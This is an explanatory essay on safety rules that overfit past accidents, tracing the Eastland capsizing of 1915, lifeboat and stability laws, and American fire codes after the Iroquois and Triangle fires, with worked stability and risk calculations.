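# Safety rules that overfit the last accident, from the Eastland capsizing to AI

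## What it means for a safety rule to overfit an accident

On 24 July 1915 the excursion steamer Eastland rolled over at a Chicago wharf, and 844 people died. Its upper decks were heavier because the owners had added lifeboats and rafts after the Titanic sank. Lawmakers and engineers write many safety rules in response to a recent failure. These are called reactive rules, while anticipatory rules guard against harms that have not happened yet. Shipping, building, aviation and banking all have many reactive rules, and some of the first laws on artificial intelligence also followed visible incidents. A common complaint about reactive rules is that they fit the last accident too well.

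The term "overfitting" comes from statistics. A statistician fits a model to a sample to capture patterns that will hold in new cases. A very flexible model also matches the noise, meaning the quirks of that one sample, so it describes the old data closely but predicts new data badly. The usual example is a curve that passes through all ten scattered points on a graph. A straight line would miss most of them slightly but predict an eleventh more accurately.

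A rule overfits when its makers fit it so closely to one accident's details that it works badly for other accidents. Rule-makers often have only one event to learn from, so every detail, including the weather, the hour and the make of a valve, correlates perfectly with disaster. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that investigators of one complicated accident may be unable to tell whether the conditions before it were precursors, which would signal danger again, or only a coincidence of random events. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines the more general problem of how organisations interpret their history from a few rare events. Rule-makers must also choose how broad a lesson to draw. One lesson from the Titanic is that it had too few lifeboat seats, and another is that its owners trusted it not to sink, and these lead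 to quite different rules. *Wisdom in the Wild* (2022) considers the same choice for organisations that live through a series of one-off events and must decide how finely to record each one.

There is a mathematical limit to what we can learn from past accidents. In a random sample of outcomes, the missing mass is the probability that the next draw will be something not yet in the sample. For safety, it is the chance that the next disaster will happen in a way nobody has seen. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can estimate this probability to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution, so an estimator must assume something about the distribution. But engineers can also use knowledge that doesn't come from accidents. A naval architect can calculate that weight high in a hull makes a ship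 less stable, whether or not any ship has capsized for that reason. Overfitting is therefore partly a failure to use such knowledge.

### New hazards, missed mechanisms and misread accidents

Critics use the charge of overfitting for three failures that have different causes and need different cures.

A new hazard is a danger that the safety measure itself creates or increases. The Eastland is the standard example. In *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?*, Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who wrote on reactor safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, named the pattern after the ship. He uses the phrase for well-meant efforts to raise safety that end up lowering it, and he finds two more cases in the emergency cooling systems of nuclear reactors. Nichols and Wildavsky had explained why this happens in the same industry in *Nuclear Power Regulation* in 1987. They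 argued that safety in operation is "not merely additive", because each new device interacts with the rest of the plant, and some of those interactions are dangerous.

In law and policy the same idea is called a risk trade-off, a term made familiar by *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. In their terms, the target risk is the danger a regulator sets out to reduce, and the countervailing risk is the danger the measure adds. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, sets out their four kinds of trade-off, which depend on whether the added danger is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. In a risk offset both stay the same, as when lifeboats added to prevent drowning make a ship more likely to capsize. In a risk substitution the same people face a different danger, as when reducing chlorine in the water supply lowers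 their risk of cancer but raises their risk of infection. A risk transfer puts the same type of danger on other people. In a risk transformation the danger and the people both change, as when workers clearing a toxic waste site risk injury to lower the neighbours' risk of disease.

Air bags are a risk transfer whose benefits and harms have been counted. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (an iatrogenic illness is one that medical care causes), cites a 1997 federal count. Driver-side air bags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side bags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is one death for every 79 lives saved on the driver's side and one for every five on the passenger's. Air bags created a new hazard, a serious one for children, but they saved many more people than they killed. Lochbaum's phrase would not fit them, since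 he means measures that leave people less safe on balance. Wiener also points out that a weaker bag would spare some children and lose some adults, but a "smart" bag could protect both groups better, so a regulator need not simply choose between them.

A mechanism is the chain of physical, human or financial steps by which an accident happens. A missed mechanism is one that a rule doesn't guard against because the last accident happened another way. The rule itself may contain no mistakes. If a warehouse burns down because of bad wiring and the city begins to inspect the wiring of every warehouse, the next fire may start from a welder's torch, but the inspections may still have been worthwhile.

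Political scientists use the idea of a focusing event to explain why lawmakers so often deal with one route at a time. John Kingdon argued that a problem usually needs a push before people in government attend to it, and that a crisis or disaster can supply one. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition to events that are sudden, relatively rare and harmful, so that researchers could study them systematically. A focusing event also gives advocates of a particular policy better arguments. Birkland (2018) says the idea that the resulting law will address the real problem needs careful thought, though he calls it appealing.

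Esty reports Graham and Wiener's view that policy often follows "recent, big, visible problems" while slower harms may be objectively worse. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, aroused far stronger feeling than the burning of coal, despite coal's well-documented harm to the air. Graham and Wiener also give causes unrelated to public emotion. A side effect may fall outside the regulator's legal remit, or on people who have no voice in the decision, and Congress writes laws through committees that each oversee one piece of the whole. The legal scholar Donald Hornstein, however, held that the best environmental law comes from moments of public alarm, because alarm pushes Congress past its habit of shirking. Esty answers with one of Hornstein's own examples, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, which led to the Superfund clean-up programme. Esty describes the programme as widely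 seen as wasteful and badly designed.

Rule-makers can also misread an accident before they write the rule. They may blame a coincidental detail or overlook the cause, and then write a rule against the wrong thing. This comes closest to overfitting in the statistician's sense, since they have fitted the rule to noise. Tamuz notes that the struggle over liability can obscure the factors that contributed to an accident, because the parties are busy casting blame. The need for an agreed story can also lead to error. March and colleagues observe that organisations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right, and after a disaster the pressure to agree is strong.

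The remedy for misreading an accident is better evidence about it. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends treating a rare accident as a detailed story that can teach many things, rather than as a single data point. Tamuz looks to near misses to enlarge the sample. Near misses also help with missed mechanisms, because some of them will have come close to disaster in a way that no accident yet has. Neither remedy does much about new hazards, which require checking how the proposed measure will affect the rest of the ship or plant.

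### Sound rules that people weaken or ignore

A good rule can fail without being overfitted, because lawmakers may weaken it, operators may ignore it, or regulators may exempt existing ships, buildings or firms (known as grandfathering). If the next accident then happens the same way as the last, the rule-makers had identified the right danger and somebody failed to act on it. The test is whether the accident would still have happened if everyone had complied and old equipment had been covered.

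Lochbaum's own field, nuclear power, offers a contrast with his Eastland cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53* looks at trouble in American nuclear plants that investigators traced to non-compliance. It treats this recurring finding as a tacit endorsement of the requirements, meaning that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets good rules but struggles to enforce them. That inference is fair, but when operators repeatedly break a rule, the rule may ask for something that crews cannot practically do, in which case the drafting is partly at fault.

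### A worked example

Imagine an industry in which disaster can come about by ten mechanisms, each with a 1% chance of causing one in any year. The total is about 10% a year, or roughly one disaster a decade. (Strictly, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, because two could fall in the same year. At this size simple addition is close enough.)

Suppose one of the ten mechanisms causes a disaster, and lawmakers respond with a rule that cuts its risk from 1% to 0.1%. The total would fall to 9.1% if the rule had no other effects. But if the rule also adds 0.5 percentage points to each of two other mechanisms, the total becomes 0.1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + (7 × 1), or 10.1%. The rule has almost eliminated the accident it was meant to prevent, but it has made the industry slightly more dangerous. A rule lowers the total only if it removes more risk from its target than it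 adds elsewhere. This rule removes 0.9 points, so it would break even if it added 0.45 points to each of the two other mechanisms.

A rule based on a misread accident is worse. If it guards against a detail that played no part in the disaster, it has no benefit, and the same two side effects raise the total from 10% to 11%.

Without side effects, the rule lowers the total risk to 9.1%, and 9 of those 9.1 points come from the nine mechanisms it does not touch. About 99 times in 100, then, the next disaster will come from one of those nine. A successful rule against one mechanism produces this result, although people often cite it as evidence that the rule was fighting the last war. A better criticism is that lawmakers could have spent the same effort on a broader measure. Reducing the risk from all ten mechanisms by a tenth would lower the total by a full point, slightly more than the 0.9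 points gained by nearly eliminating one.

### What a fair charge must answer

The claim that a rule overfitted an accident depends on what would have happened without the rule, which is hard to establish. Lochbaum writes that the Eastland very likely would not have capsized if the Titanic had not sunk. Whether he is right depends on how unstable the Eastland already was before the lifeboats were added. Wiener discusses the argument that removing asbestos puts the removal workers at risk. He says the proper measure is the difference in danger between that job and the work they would otherwise have done. He does not vouch for the trade-offs he lists and expects that some of the claims are exaggerated. He also thinks risk regulation has almost surely done more good than harm overall, but concedes that it is difficult to model what would have happened without it.

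Accident statistics are seldom enough to show whether a rule overfits. In the imagined industry, distinguishing a yearly risk of 10% from one of 9.1% would take nearly 9,000 years of records before the rule and as many after it, if a gap of two standard errors counts as detectable. Distinguishing 10% from 10.1% would take about 700,000 years of records in each period. Real industries can pool records from many ships or aircraft, which shortens the wait, but for rare disasters a charge of overfitting usually has to rest on evidence about the mechanism, such as a stability calculation or a test of the device.

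Foreseeability also matters, because saying that a rule overfits an accident partly accuses its makers of carelessness. Wiener sensibly wants regulators to keep down the combined burden of looking for side effects and leaving them unaddressed, which rules out both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects". A regulator who misses an obscure interaction after a reasonable search has not been careless, and a long search does harm of its own if people stay exposed to the original danger in the meantime. The case against the rule-makers is much stronger if someone warned them and they went ahead without checking.

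Nobody sees the accidents that a rule prevents, so most preventive rules are never vindicated as clearly as the American rule on station blackout. A station blackout is the loss of a nuclear plant's outside power together with its own emergency supply. The industry thought the rule excessive and argued that the two were extremely unlikely to fail at once, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was not persuaded. On 20 March 1990, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design*, a reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia lost its connection to the grid while one of its two emergency diesel generators was taken apart. The other started automatically and ran for 70 seconds before a fault stopped it, leaving the reactor without either supply.

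Any collection of rules that went wrong has the same problem. In *Redistributing Risk*, a 1985 article about safety measures that move danger from one place to another, Whipple admits that no one knows how common such cases are. He adds that many, if not most, measures work without any conspicuous shift in risk. Those measures leave little to write about, so even a long list of cases like the Eastland can't be used to estimate how often safety rules backfire.

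## 1912 to 1915: Lifeboats for all and the Eastland capsizing

The Chicago steamer Eastland had nearly capsized eleven years before it rolled over in 1915. The boats and rafts added that year weighed at most about 14 tons on a ship of some 2,600. The usual account is that they made the ship top-heavy, and that they were added because Congress demanded more lifeboats after the Titanic sank with too few. Much of this is true, although the new law was not yet in force. Judging how much the added boats and rafts contributed requires a little of the theory of why ships stay upright.

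### What keeps a ship upright

A ship's weight pulls down through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes up through the centre of buoyancy, which is the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship leans, the underwater part changes shape and the centre of buoyancy moves towards the low side. The metacentre is the point where a vertical line through the new centre of buoyancy crosses the ship's centre line. The Marine Review (1915), a Cleveland shipping magazine, explained in the September after the disaster that the two forces turn the ship upright if the metacentre is above the centre of gravity, and roll it further over if the metacentre is below.

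Metacentric height is the distance from the centre of gravity up to the metacentre. At small angles, the turning force that rights a ship equals its displacement (total weight) times the metacentric height times the sine of the angle of lean. Halving the metacentric height halves the ship's resistance to leaning.

A ship with a very large metacentric height is stiff and behaves badly at sea. Eric Christensen, a retired Coast Guard captain, explains that designers of passenger ships preferred a small metacentric height because the ship then rolled more slowly and passengers were more comfortable (Christensen (2015), in *Remembering The Eastland*). The Marine Review quoted a textbook that reported broad agreement on a minimum of one foot for a medium-sized steamer with a full cargo, but also mentioned a ship that had done well with 0.6 feet.

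Passengers make this harder because they move. The Marine Review put the weight of everyone on the Eastland at about 193 tons. If they drifted to one side until their average position was one foot from the centre line, a 2,600-ton ship with a metacentric height of three feet would lean about 1.4 degrees. With a metacentric height of four inches, it would lean about 13 degrees.

Loose water also reduces stability. When a ship leans, the water in a part-filled tank runs to the low side and its weight pushes the ship further over. In a full tank, the water cannot shift. Naval architects express the effect as a loss of metacentric height. For a rectangular tank, the loss is the tank's length times the cube of its width, divided by 12 and then by the volume of water the ship displaces. The loss does not depend on the water's depth, so at small angles a shallow layer does as much harm as half a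 tank. Width matters most because it is cubed, so builders divide tanks down the middle. In a ship of the Eastland's size, one part-filled tank 50 feet long and 15 feet wide (assumed dimensions) would reduce the metacentric height by about two inches.

But the water's weight also makes the ship more stable, because it sits low in the hull and lowers the centre of gravity. Full tanks therefore make a ship much more stable. Nearly empty tanks may leave it less stable than dry ones would, and a crew filling empty tanks has to pass through that stage.

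Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* wrongly defines metacentric height as the distance between fully upright and the lean beyond which a ship will capsize. That is an angle, but metacentric height is a length, and the article's figures for the Eastland, in feet and inches, make sense only under the correct definition.

### From the Titanic to the new licence

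The Titanic had lifeboat seats for only about half the people on board when it sank in April 1912. American rules set a ship's lifeboat space by its gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. Christensen writes that in the same month, the head of the Steamboat Inspection Service, the federal agency that licensed passenger steamers, issued a circular that based lifeboat space on the number of passengers instead. The circular also reminded local inspectors that overloading was a concern on excursion steamers and told them they would be personally responsible for an accident related to stability.

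The new rule at first lowered the Eastland's passenger limit from 2,200 to 2,000 for the 1913 season, because the ship did not have enough lifeboat and raft space for 2,200. Its owners could raise the limit again by adding boats.

The *United States Senate Inquiry* into the Titanic recommended lifeboats for every passenger and crew member. Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin was already promoting a bill on sailors' working conditions that would, among other things, end imprisonment for desertion. The lifeboat requirements became part of that bill.

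In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive of the Detroit and Cleveland Navigation Company, warned Congress about the seamen's bill. He said some Great Lakes steamers had such shallow drafts that they "would turn 'turtle'" with the additional weight on their upper decks. Christensen writes that Schantz was addressing the Senate Commerce Committee. It was more probably a House committee, because the Senate had already passed the bill on 3 October, according to a naval architects' resolution reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, an online archive. The Monthly Catalog entry for the lifeboat hearings, *Seamen's bill, life boat equipment, hearings on S. 136*, dates them to 13 to 19 December without naming a chamber.

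The first Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention was only indirectly connected to the Eastland's extra boats. Governments adopted it in London on 20 January 1914, but the First World War kept it from coming into force as planned, and it did not govern excursions on Lake Michigan. The seamen's bill took its lifeboat provisions for ocean-going ships largely from the convention and applied them in a modified form on the Great Lakes, according to a congressional committee report quoted in another document from Maritime History of the Great Lakes. Some popular accounts blame the treaty for the extra boats. Lochbaum, for example, writes that the owners installed them to comply with the new SOLAS laws.

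President Woodrow Wilson signed the Seamen's Act on 4 March 1915, and it was to take effect on 4 November. The Eastland's owners, the St. Joseph-Chicago Steamship Company, had bought the ship the year before for $150,000. They knew little about it. One company official told the coroner's inquest that they had bought it at a bargain, and added, "All I do is sign blank checks."

According to Christensen, the owners worried that the Act would cut their passenger limit, so they decided to add boats for the 1915 season before any reduction could take effect. In early July they put three more lifeboats and six more rafts, weighing an estimated 10 to 14 tons, on the hurricane deck, the highest deck. Robert Reid, a federal inspector, then amended the licence to allow 2,570 people (2,500 passengers and 70 crew). A newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers gives the previous limit as 2,200 passengers.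 Reid testified that the owners had met the law's requirements for life preservers, boats and rafts, and that he had seen the ship carry 3,000 people safely.

Even with the new boats, the Eastland did not have lifeboat space for everyone on board, although Lochbaum says that it did. By Christensen's count it carried 11 boats and 37 rafts with room for 776 people, less than a third of its passengers. In 1903 it had carried six boats with room for 120. There were life jackets for everyone.

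### The morning of 24 July

The Eastland was the first of five steamers due to take Western Electric employees and their families to a picnic across the lake. About 50 people boarded a minute, and Estep (1915), who reported on the disaster for The Marine Review, puts the total at 2,572.

Peter Erickson, a 19-year-old oiler, testified that the crew had emptied some of the ballast tanks at about 6:30 that morning, as they did every morning in Chicago. The Marine Review printed his account and that of Fred Snow, the second assistant engineer, who had joined the ship two days earlier. Soon after 7:00 the ship began to lean to port, away from the wharf. The chief engineer, Joseph Erickson, had the crew let water into two of the five tanks on the other side. Snow said he had been told to use only those two because they responded most quickly.

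The ship leaned 10 to 15 degrees and righted itself twice in about 20 minutes. The third time, it kept leaning. Christensen writes that water came in through open portholes and hatches at about 30 degrees, and that the ship was lost at 45 degrees. By 7:30 it was lying on its side in 20 feet of water, still tied to the dock.

The Eastland rolled over too quickly for anyone to launch a lifeboat. A Washington dispatch printed in The Marine Review reported that the lifeboats slid from their places as the ship rolled and swept many people into the river. The same dispatch, written within weeks of the disaster, criticized the seamen's law for covering lifeboats and rafts but neither fire nor hull construction. More lifeboats help people on a ship that sinks slowly and upright in open water, but they could not help people trapped inside the Eastland's hull after it rolled over beside a city street.

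### How much difference the lifeboats made

Adding weight above a ship's centre of gravity raises that centre by the added weight times its height above the centre, divided by the ship's displacement. If the hurricane deck was 30 feet above the centre of gravity and the ship displaced about 2,600 tons, the high estimate of 14 tons gives a rise of 14 × 30 ÷ 2,600, or 0.16 feet, which is about two inches. With 10 tons, the rise is 1.4 inches. This calculation leaves out a small movement of the metacentre as the ship settles deeper in the water.

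The economist and transport historian George W. Hilton wrote the standard history of the disaster, *Eastland* (1995). According to Hilton, a ship whose passengers moved about so much would normally have had a metacentric height of two to four feet when fully loaded. Smithsonian magazine, which draws on the book, reports that changes to the Eastland had cut its metacentric height to four inches. The article does not state what ballast or passenger load that figure assumes, which matters a great deal for a ship like this one.

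If the four-inch figure is right, the boats and rafts added in July removed between a quarter and a third of the stability the Eastland would otherwise have had. But the ship needed another 20 inches to reach even the low end of Hilton's normal range, and the boats and rafts account for only two of those inches.

The same method works for estimating other changes. The weights in the table come from accounts of the disaster, except the 100 tons of ballast, which is a round number for comparison. The heights are assumptions.

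| Change | Weight | Assumed position | Effect on metacentric height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boats and six rafts, July 1915 | 10 to 14 tons | 30 feet above the centre of gravity | 1.4 to 1.9 inches lost |
| 300 more passengers under the new licence | 22.5 tons | 15 feet above | 1.6 inches lost |
| Concrete laid on the decks | 15 to 60 tons | 10 feet above | 0.7 to 2.8 inches lost |
| Each 100 tons of water in full ballast tanks | 100 tons | 10 feet below | about 4.5 inches gained |

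The 300 extra passengers should be counted with the lifeboats, because the new boats entitled the owners to carry them. Together they weighed more than the boats. It is less certain how many of the ship's 37 rafts, at about 1,100 pounds each, were added after the Titanic. Only six date from July 1915. If the other 31 were also added after the Titanic, they would account for another 2.4 inches. The worst-case figures for boats, rafts and passengers total about six inches, less than a third of the 20-inch deficit.

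### Other causes

The Eastland's problems began with its design. Its builder, the Jenks Shipbuilding Company of Port Huron, Michigan, had never built a passenger ship before. Christensen reports that the yard apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a passenger deck after calculating the metacentric height, and that nobody tested the finished ship. The Marine Review doubted that competent engineers had made any stability calculations.

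The ship also had to be shallow enough to cross the sandbar at South Haven, Michigan, so the builders gave it five ballast tanks on each side that the crew could fill in deeper water. Because of the pipework, the crew could not pump water from one side to the other, or fill one side while emptying the other. The tanks had no gauges, so the engineers judged how full they were mostly by how long the pumps had been running.

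In July 1904 the Eastland nearly capsized on its way back from South Haven. Ira Mansfield, a longtime hull inspector in Chicago, told federal investigators that it leaned about 20 degrees with 2,270 people on board, about 1,200 of them on the roof, where orders allowed no more than 600. (Smithsonian magazine gives a total of 3,000.) Frank Dority, the captain at the time, testified that he had been trying to cross the bar without water ballast. In testimony printed in The Marine Review, he said the ship was safe if its tanks were filled and the water properly distributed, and "cranky" only when somebody mishandled the ballast.

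The inspectors drew the right lesson from that near miss and ordered the captain, the chief engineer and the company president to keep water in the tanks at all times. But the ship later changed owners several times, and the order was no longer followed. Nils Nelson, the supervising inspector in Cleveland while the ship worked on Lake Erie, said he would never have licensed it for even 2,000 passengers if he had thought the tanks would go unused. He had cautioned two of its chief engineers about this, but not Joseph Erickson.

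By September 1915 The Marine Review judged that most of the evidence showed the tanks "empty or practically so" when the ship capsized, and that this undoubtedly explained the fatal instability. The figures in the table support giving ballast a large share of the blame, since 100 tons of water in full tanks would have more than offset the effect of the July boats. The attempt to correct the lean may also have made the ship less stable for a few minutes. Two part-filled tanks of the size assumed earlier would together reduce the metacentric height by about four inches, which is all the ship is supposed to have had.

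The owners had also laid concrete on the decks, where the wood was rotting. Christensen dates this to the spring of 1915 and gives estimates of its weight from 30 to nearly 60 tons. Other accounts date it to 1914 and put the weight at 15 to 20 tons. Nobody calculated how the concrete would affect the ship's stability, just as nobody had calculated the effect of the two lifeboats that earlier owners voluntarily added in 1905, seven years before the Titanic sank.

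No inspector could have required such a calculation. Reid and his colleagues testified repeatedly that the law did not permit them to examine a ship's stability. William Redfield, the Secretary of Commerce, asked Nelson whether he could calculate the metacentric height of the ships in his district with the staff he had. Nelson said he could not, but agreed that the government should. So the 1912 circular made inspectors answerable for accidents involving stability while the law kept them from measuring it. An owner who wanted to carry 300 more people had to provide more boats and rafts, but did not have to show that the ship could bear the weight.

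### Whether the lifeboats caused the capsizing

Hilton concluded that the ship was to blame, because it was poorly designed and the safety measures taken after the Titanic had made it top-heavy. The best evidence for this is the timing. The Eastland had leaned badly many times in 12 years and had always righted itself, but it capsized three weeks after the boats were added, with its new full load of passengers. The physics is also consistent with his conclusion. In the earlier example, where the passengers' average position moves one foot to the side, a ship with four inches of metacentric height leans by about 13 degrees. With the six inches the Eastland might have had without the new boats, it leans by about 8.5 degrees. Because water could enter through open portholes close to the waterline, a few degrees might have determined whether the ship capsized.

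But the timing fits other explanations equally well. The concrete may have been only a few months old, one of the engineers had been aboard for two days, and the crew were emptying tanks that inspectors had once ordered kept full. The ship had also nearly capsized in 1904 with its original six lifeboats. The lifeboats added in July probably contributed, and the ship might have stayed upright that morning without them. But Lochbaum overstates the evidence in saying that it very likely would not have capsized if the Titanic had not sunk, because a ship with six inches of metacentric height and empty tanks was in great danger even without the added boats.

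The official inquiries never settled what caused the capsizing. A federal board sent a preliminary report to Redfield on 5 August 1915, but a grand jury's criminal investigation prevented it from completing its final report. The captain and the chief engineer gave no formal testimony because they were facing indictment. After more than two decades of litigation, most of the blame fell on Joseph Erickson for mismanaging the ballast. He had died by then, and Hilton considered him a convenient scapegoat. Tamuz describes this difficulty, in which the struggle over liability hides the causes of an accident.

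The Washington dispatch in The Marine Review said that the seamen's act had "absolutely no bearing" on the case, and that the ship would have been in the same condition had the act been in force. The magazine had no reason to protect the act, since its own editorial complained that recent legislation, including the act, had added to the confusion in maritime law. The dispatch is right that the act did not yet bind anyone. But the owners were already acting on it, and the 1912 circular, which was in force, gave them a reason to add boats.

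The rules did not force the Eastland's owners to add lifeboats. They could have carried fewer passengers, as the previous owners had in 1913, but they added the boats because more passengers meant more fares. This weakens the case against the lawmakers but does not eliminate it. When a rule lets owners either carry fewer passengers or add dangerous weight to the top deck, lawmakers should expect some owners to add the weight.

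Schantz's warning makes it harder to excuse Congress, because he was right about the mechanism and Congress could have checked. Its members had reasons to discount him, since he worked for a shipping company that would have to pay for the boats, and other opponents of the bill, such as the naval architects, were arguing that it would drive American ships out of foreign trade. But an inclining test would have measured the stability of any steamer he had in mind. As The Marine Review described, the crew or inspectors move a known weight a known distance across the deck and use plumb bobs to measure how far the ship leans. The metacentric height, a measure of the ship's stability, is then the weight times the distance, divided by the displacement times the tangent of the angle.

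However, Schantz had warned about Great Lakes steamers in general, and the one ship lost was unusually unstable. Christensen notes that the United States has had no comparable loss of life on a passenger vessel since, even though the lifeboat law went into force that November. The stability tests that began at the same time deserve some of the credit.

### The stability reforms, 1915 to 1922

Within two weeks of the disaster the city of Chicago required stability tests for large passenger steamers. On 5 August a naval constructor, James Ackerson, tested the Christopher Columbus. Workers loaded 7,500 sandbags onto its top decks and then moved them all to one side. The bags weighed 375 tons, almost twice as much as everyone aboard the Eastland. The ship leaned 12 degrees, which the experts on board considered a success. According to Christensen, the modern Coast Guard limit in a simplified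 stability test is 14 degrees.

The federal board's preliminary report proposed that a panel of naval architects approve the plans and stability calculations of steam merchant ships above 100 gross tons, and any later alterations. No such ship would receive a licence until its owners had shown the board that it was safe, seaworthy and stable. Until Congress acted, inspectors were not to raise the number of passengers a ship could carry without inspecting it in person and making a written record, and owners were to carry out an inclining test if there was any reason to doubt a ship's stability.

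These proposals were also reactive, but they were less narrowly fitted to the accident than the lifeboat rules were to the Titanic. An inclining test detects a lack of stability whether it comes from lifeboats, concrete, an extra deck or a mistake in the original design. The licensing proposal is close to a goal-based rule, which sets a result and requires the operator to show that it has been met. It would have covered the July boats without mentioning lifeboats. But the test depends on the ballast in the ship at the time, so a crew who later emptied the tanks could still make the ship unstable after it had passed.

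Congress enacted the simplest of the board's recommendations first. A law of 14 February 1917 let supervising inspectors reduce passenger limits and required their approval for any increase, and a law of 10 June 1918 let people appeal against local inspectors' decisions. The panel of naval architects took much longer, though the head of the inspection service kept asking for it in his annual reports. By 1922 local inspectors could at least use the construction rules of the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that sets standards for ships, as an accepted standard for hulls, boilers and machinery. All of the recommendations eventually became federal law or regulation, and Coast Guard engineers now approve the plans of American commercial ships.

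## 1911 to the 1970s: Fire codes written one fire at a time

In 1905 American fire insurers published the first National Building Code, a model that cities could adopt as law. It grew from 242 pages of large type to 687 pages of much smaller type in the 1976 edition. Some of the growth came from new materials and building methods, and some from fires. *Evolution of Building Regulations in the United States* (1981), a history written for the federal housing department, explains that code writers changed the rules after a fire to prevent another like it, but made no systematic effort to deal with similar existing buildings.

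Rules made this way ought to overfit badly. Some did, but others worked well in buildings quite unlike the ones that had burned.

### The Iroquois Theatre, 1903

On 30 December 1903 a broken arc light set fire to a muslin curtain at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, and the fire killed 602 people out of an audience of about 1,700. The theatre had opened a month earlier and advertised itself as "Absolutely Fireproof". Duval (2006), an investigator at the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), points out in *NFPA Case Study* that the building itself may have been noncombustible, but its finishes and furnishings were not. Duval compares the fire with five theatre fires of the 19th century. In all of them stage lighting ignited something nearby, and the audience could not get out because the exits were too few, badly designed or blocked.

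The 1905 code required the exit doors of theatres and other places of "public amusement" to open outwards, which helps when a crowd presses against a door but not when people jam in the space before it. In March 1908 a fire at a school in Collinwood, Ohio, killed about 175 people, nearly all of them children. The school's doors opened outwards, but fire blocked the front door, and the children who ran to the back piled up in a vestibule that partitions had narrowed.

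### The Triangle factory, 1911

The Triangle Shirtwaist Company made blouses on the top three floors of the ten-storey Asch Building in Manhattan. On 25 March 1911 a fire there killed 146 workers, most of them young women. Locked doors, a common precaution against theft, trapped many of them, and others jumped.

New York's response went beyond fire safety. A citizens' Committee on Safety lobbied the state for an investigation, and a fire in the state capitol a few days after Triangle had made legislators more receptive, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*. On 30 June they created a commission to study manufacturing conditions throughout the state. Patrick J. Kiger writes that it investigated thousands of workplaces over the next two years, including meat-packing and chemical plants.

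The New York State Factory Investigating Commission (1915) listed the laws that followed in 1912. They covered fire drills, automatic sprinklers, rubbish removal and the protection of gas jets, as well as matters unrelated to fire, such as medical examinations for child workers. The Cry Wolf Project's *Triangle Factory Laws* adds that employers had to keep factory doors unlocked during working hours. Sprinklers became compulsory in buildings of seven or more storeys and in factories with 200 or more workers.

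Those thresholds suited a tall, crowded building like the Asch. On 22 July 1913 the Binghamton Clothing Company's factory, also in New York State, burned down in less than 20 minutes, killing 31 people. It had four storeys and at most 125 workers, which put it below both thresholds, so in this one respect the Triangle laws did overfit.

### From seven fires to one code

In June 1913, a month before the Binghamton fire, the NFPA voted to set up a Committee on Safety to Life. Insurers had founded the association in 1896, and most of its standards dealt with protecting property. The NFPA now traces its code on exits to the Triangle fire, while HUD's history calls the fire only the likely impetus.

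The committee's first annual report, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 90* (2012), drew on seven fires that had killed more than 1,000 people since 1903. They were at the Iroquois Theatre, the Collinwood school, the Triangle and Binghamton factories, another factory in Newark, a Boston lodging house and a St. Louis clubhouse. Some of the buildings were fireproof and others had timber floors, but all had inadequate exits.

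From the Triangle fire alone, an investigator could not easily have separated the effect of the exits from that of the building's height, the cotton scraps or the theft precautions. Seven fires in five kinds of building made the common factor much easier to see. But they did not show how much exit space was enough, because the committee had chosen only fires in which many people died. In the 1915 edition of their code, quoted in HUD's history, the insurers admitted that any treatment of exits was still "largely theoretical".

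The committee preferred to limit the number of people on each floor to the number the stairs could hold, as New York's factory law of 1913 did. The law's drafters assumed that a person is about 22 inches wide and stands on every other step, so a 22-inch width of stair holds about 14 people between one floor and the next. They therefore allowed 14 people per floor for every 22 inches of stair width, so that everyone in the building could stand inside the stairwell even if nobody at the bottom was moving. A 44-inch stair in a new building allowed 28 people per floor, and sprinklers raised the limit by half, to 42. If smoke filled one stairwell, people would have to crowd into the others. The committee thought this weakness acceptable as long as walls and fire doors enclosed the stairs.

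A rule based on the number of people applies as well to a school or a hotel as to a blouse factory. The insurers' code, which had based the number of exits on floor area since 1905, also switched to counting people in 1915.

The evidence for sprinklers came mostly from fires that had not become disasters. The NFPA had records of 14,714 fires in buildings with sprinklers. The sprinklers had put out 63% of these fires and held another 32% in check. One insurer of New England mills reported only 12 deaths in 40 years, four of them firemen, in factories that employed 1.5 million people. These figures probably make sprinklers look more effective than they were. HUD's history notes that the mill insurers admitted only owners who met strict fire standards, so their mills would have been safer than most anyway, and the secretary of the General Fire Extinguisher Company sat on the committee. Its chairman,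 H. W. Forster, acknowledged how hard it was to prove that sprinklers saved lives.

Sprinklers, drills and unlocked doors carried over to other buildings because in nearly all building fires, the fire grows, people find out about it, and they try to leave. A rule about the cotton scraps under Triangle's cutting tables would have addressed only one way for a fire to start. Owners also had a financial reason to go beyond the law. According to an estimate in the 1915 code, lower insurance premiums would pay for a factory's sprinklers in four to seven years.

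The committee also looked beyond the fires it had studied. It noted that most fire deaths were caused by small fires that killed a few people each, and "not by these disasters of which everybody knows". It warned that a fire in a tall office building with open stairs and lift shafts could be far worse than the Iroquois. But the Uniform Building Code, another widely used model code, had no comprehensive rules for high-rise buildings until 1973, after several high-rise fires in New York City had aroused concern.

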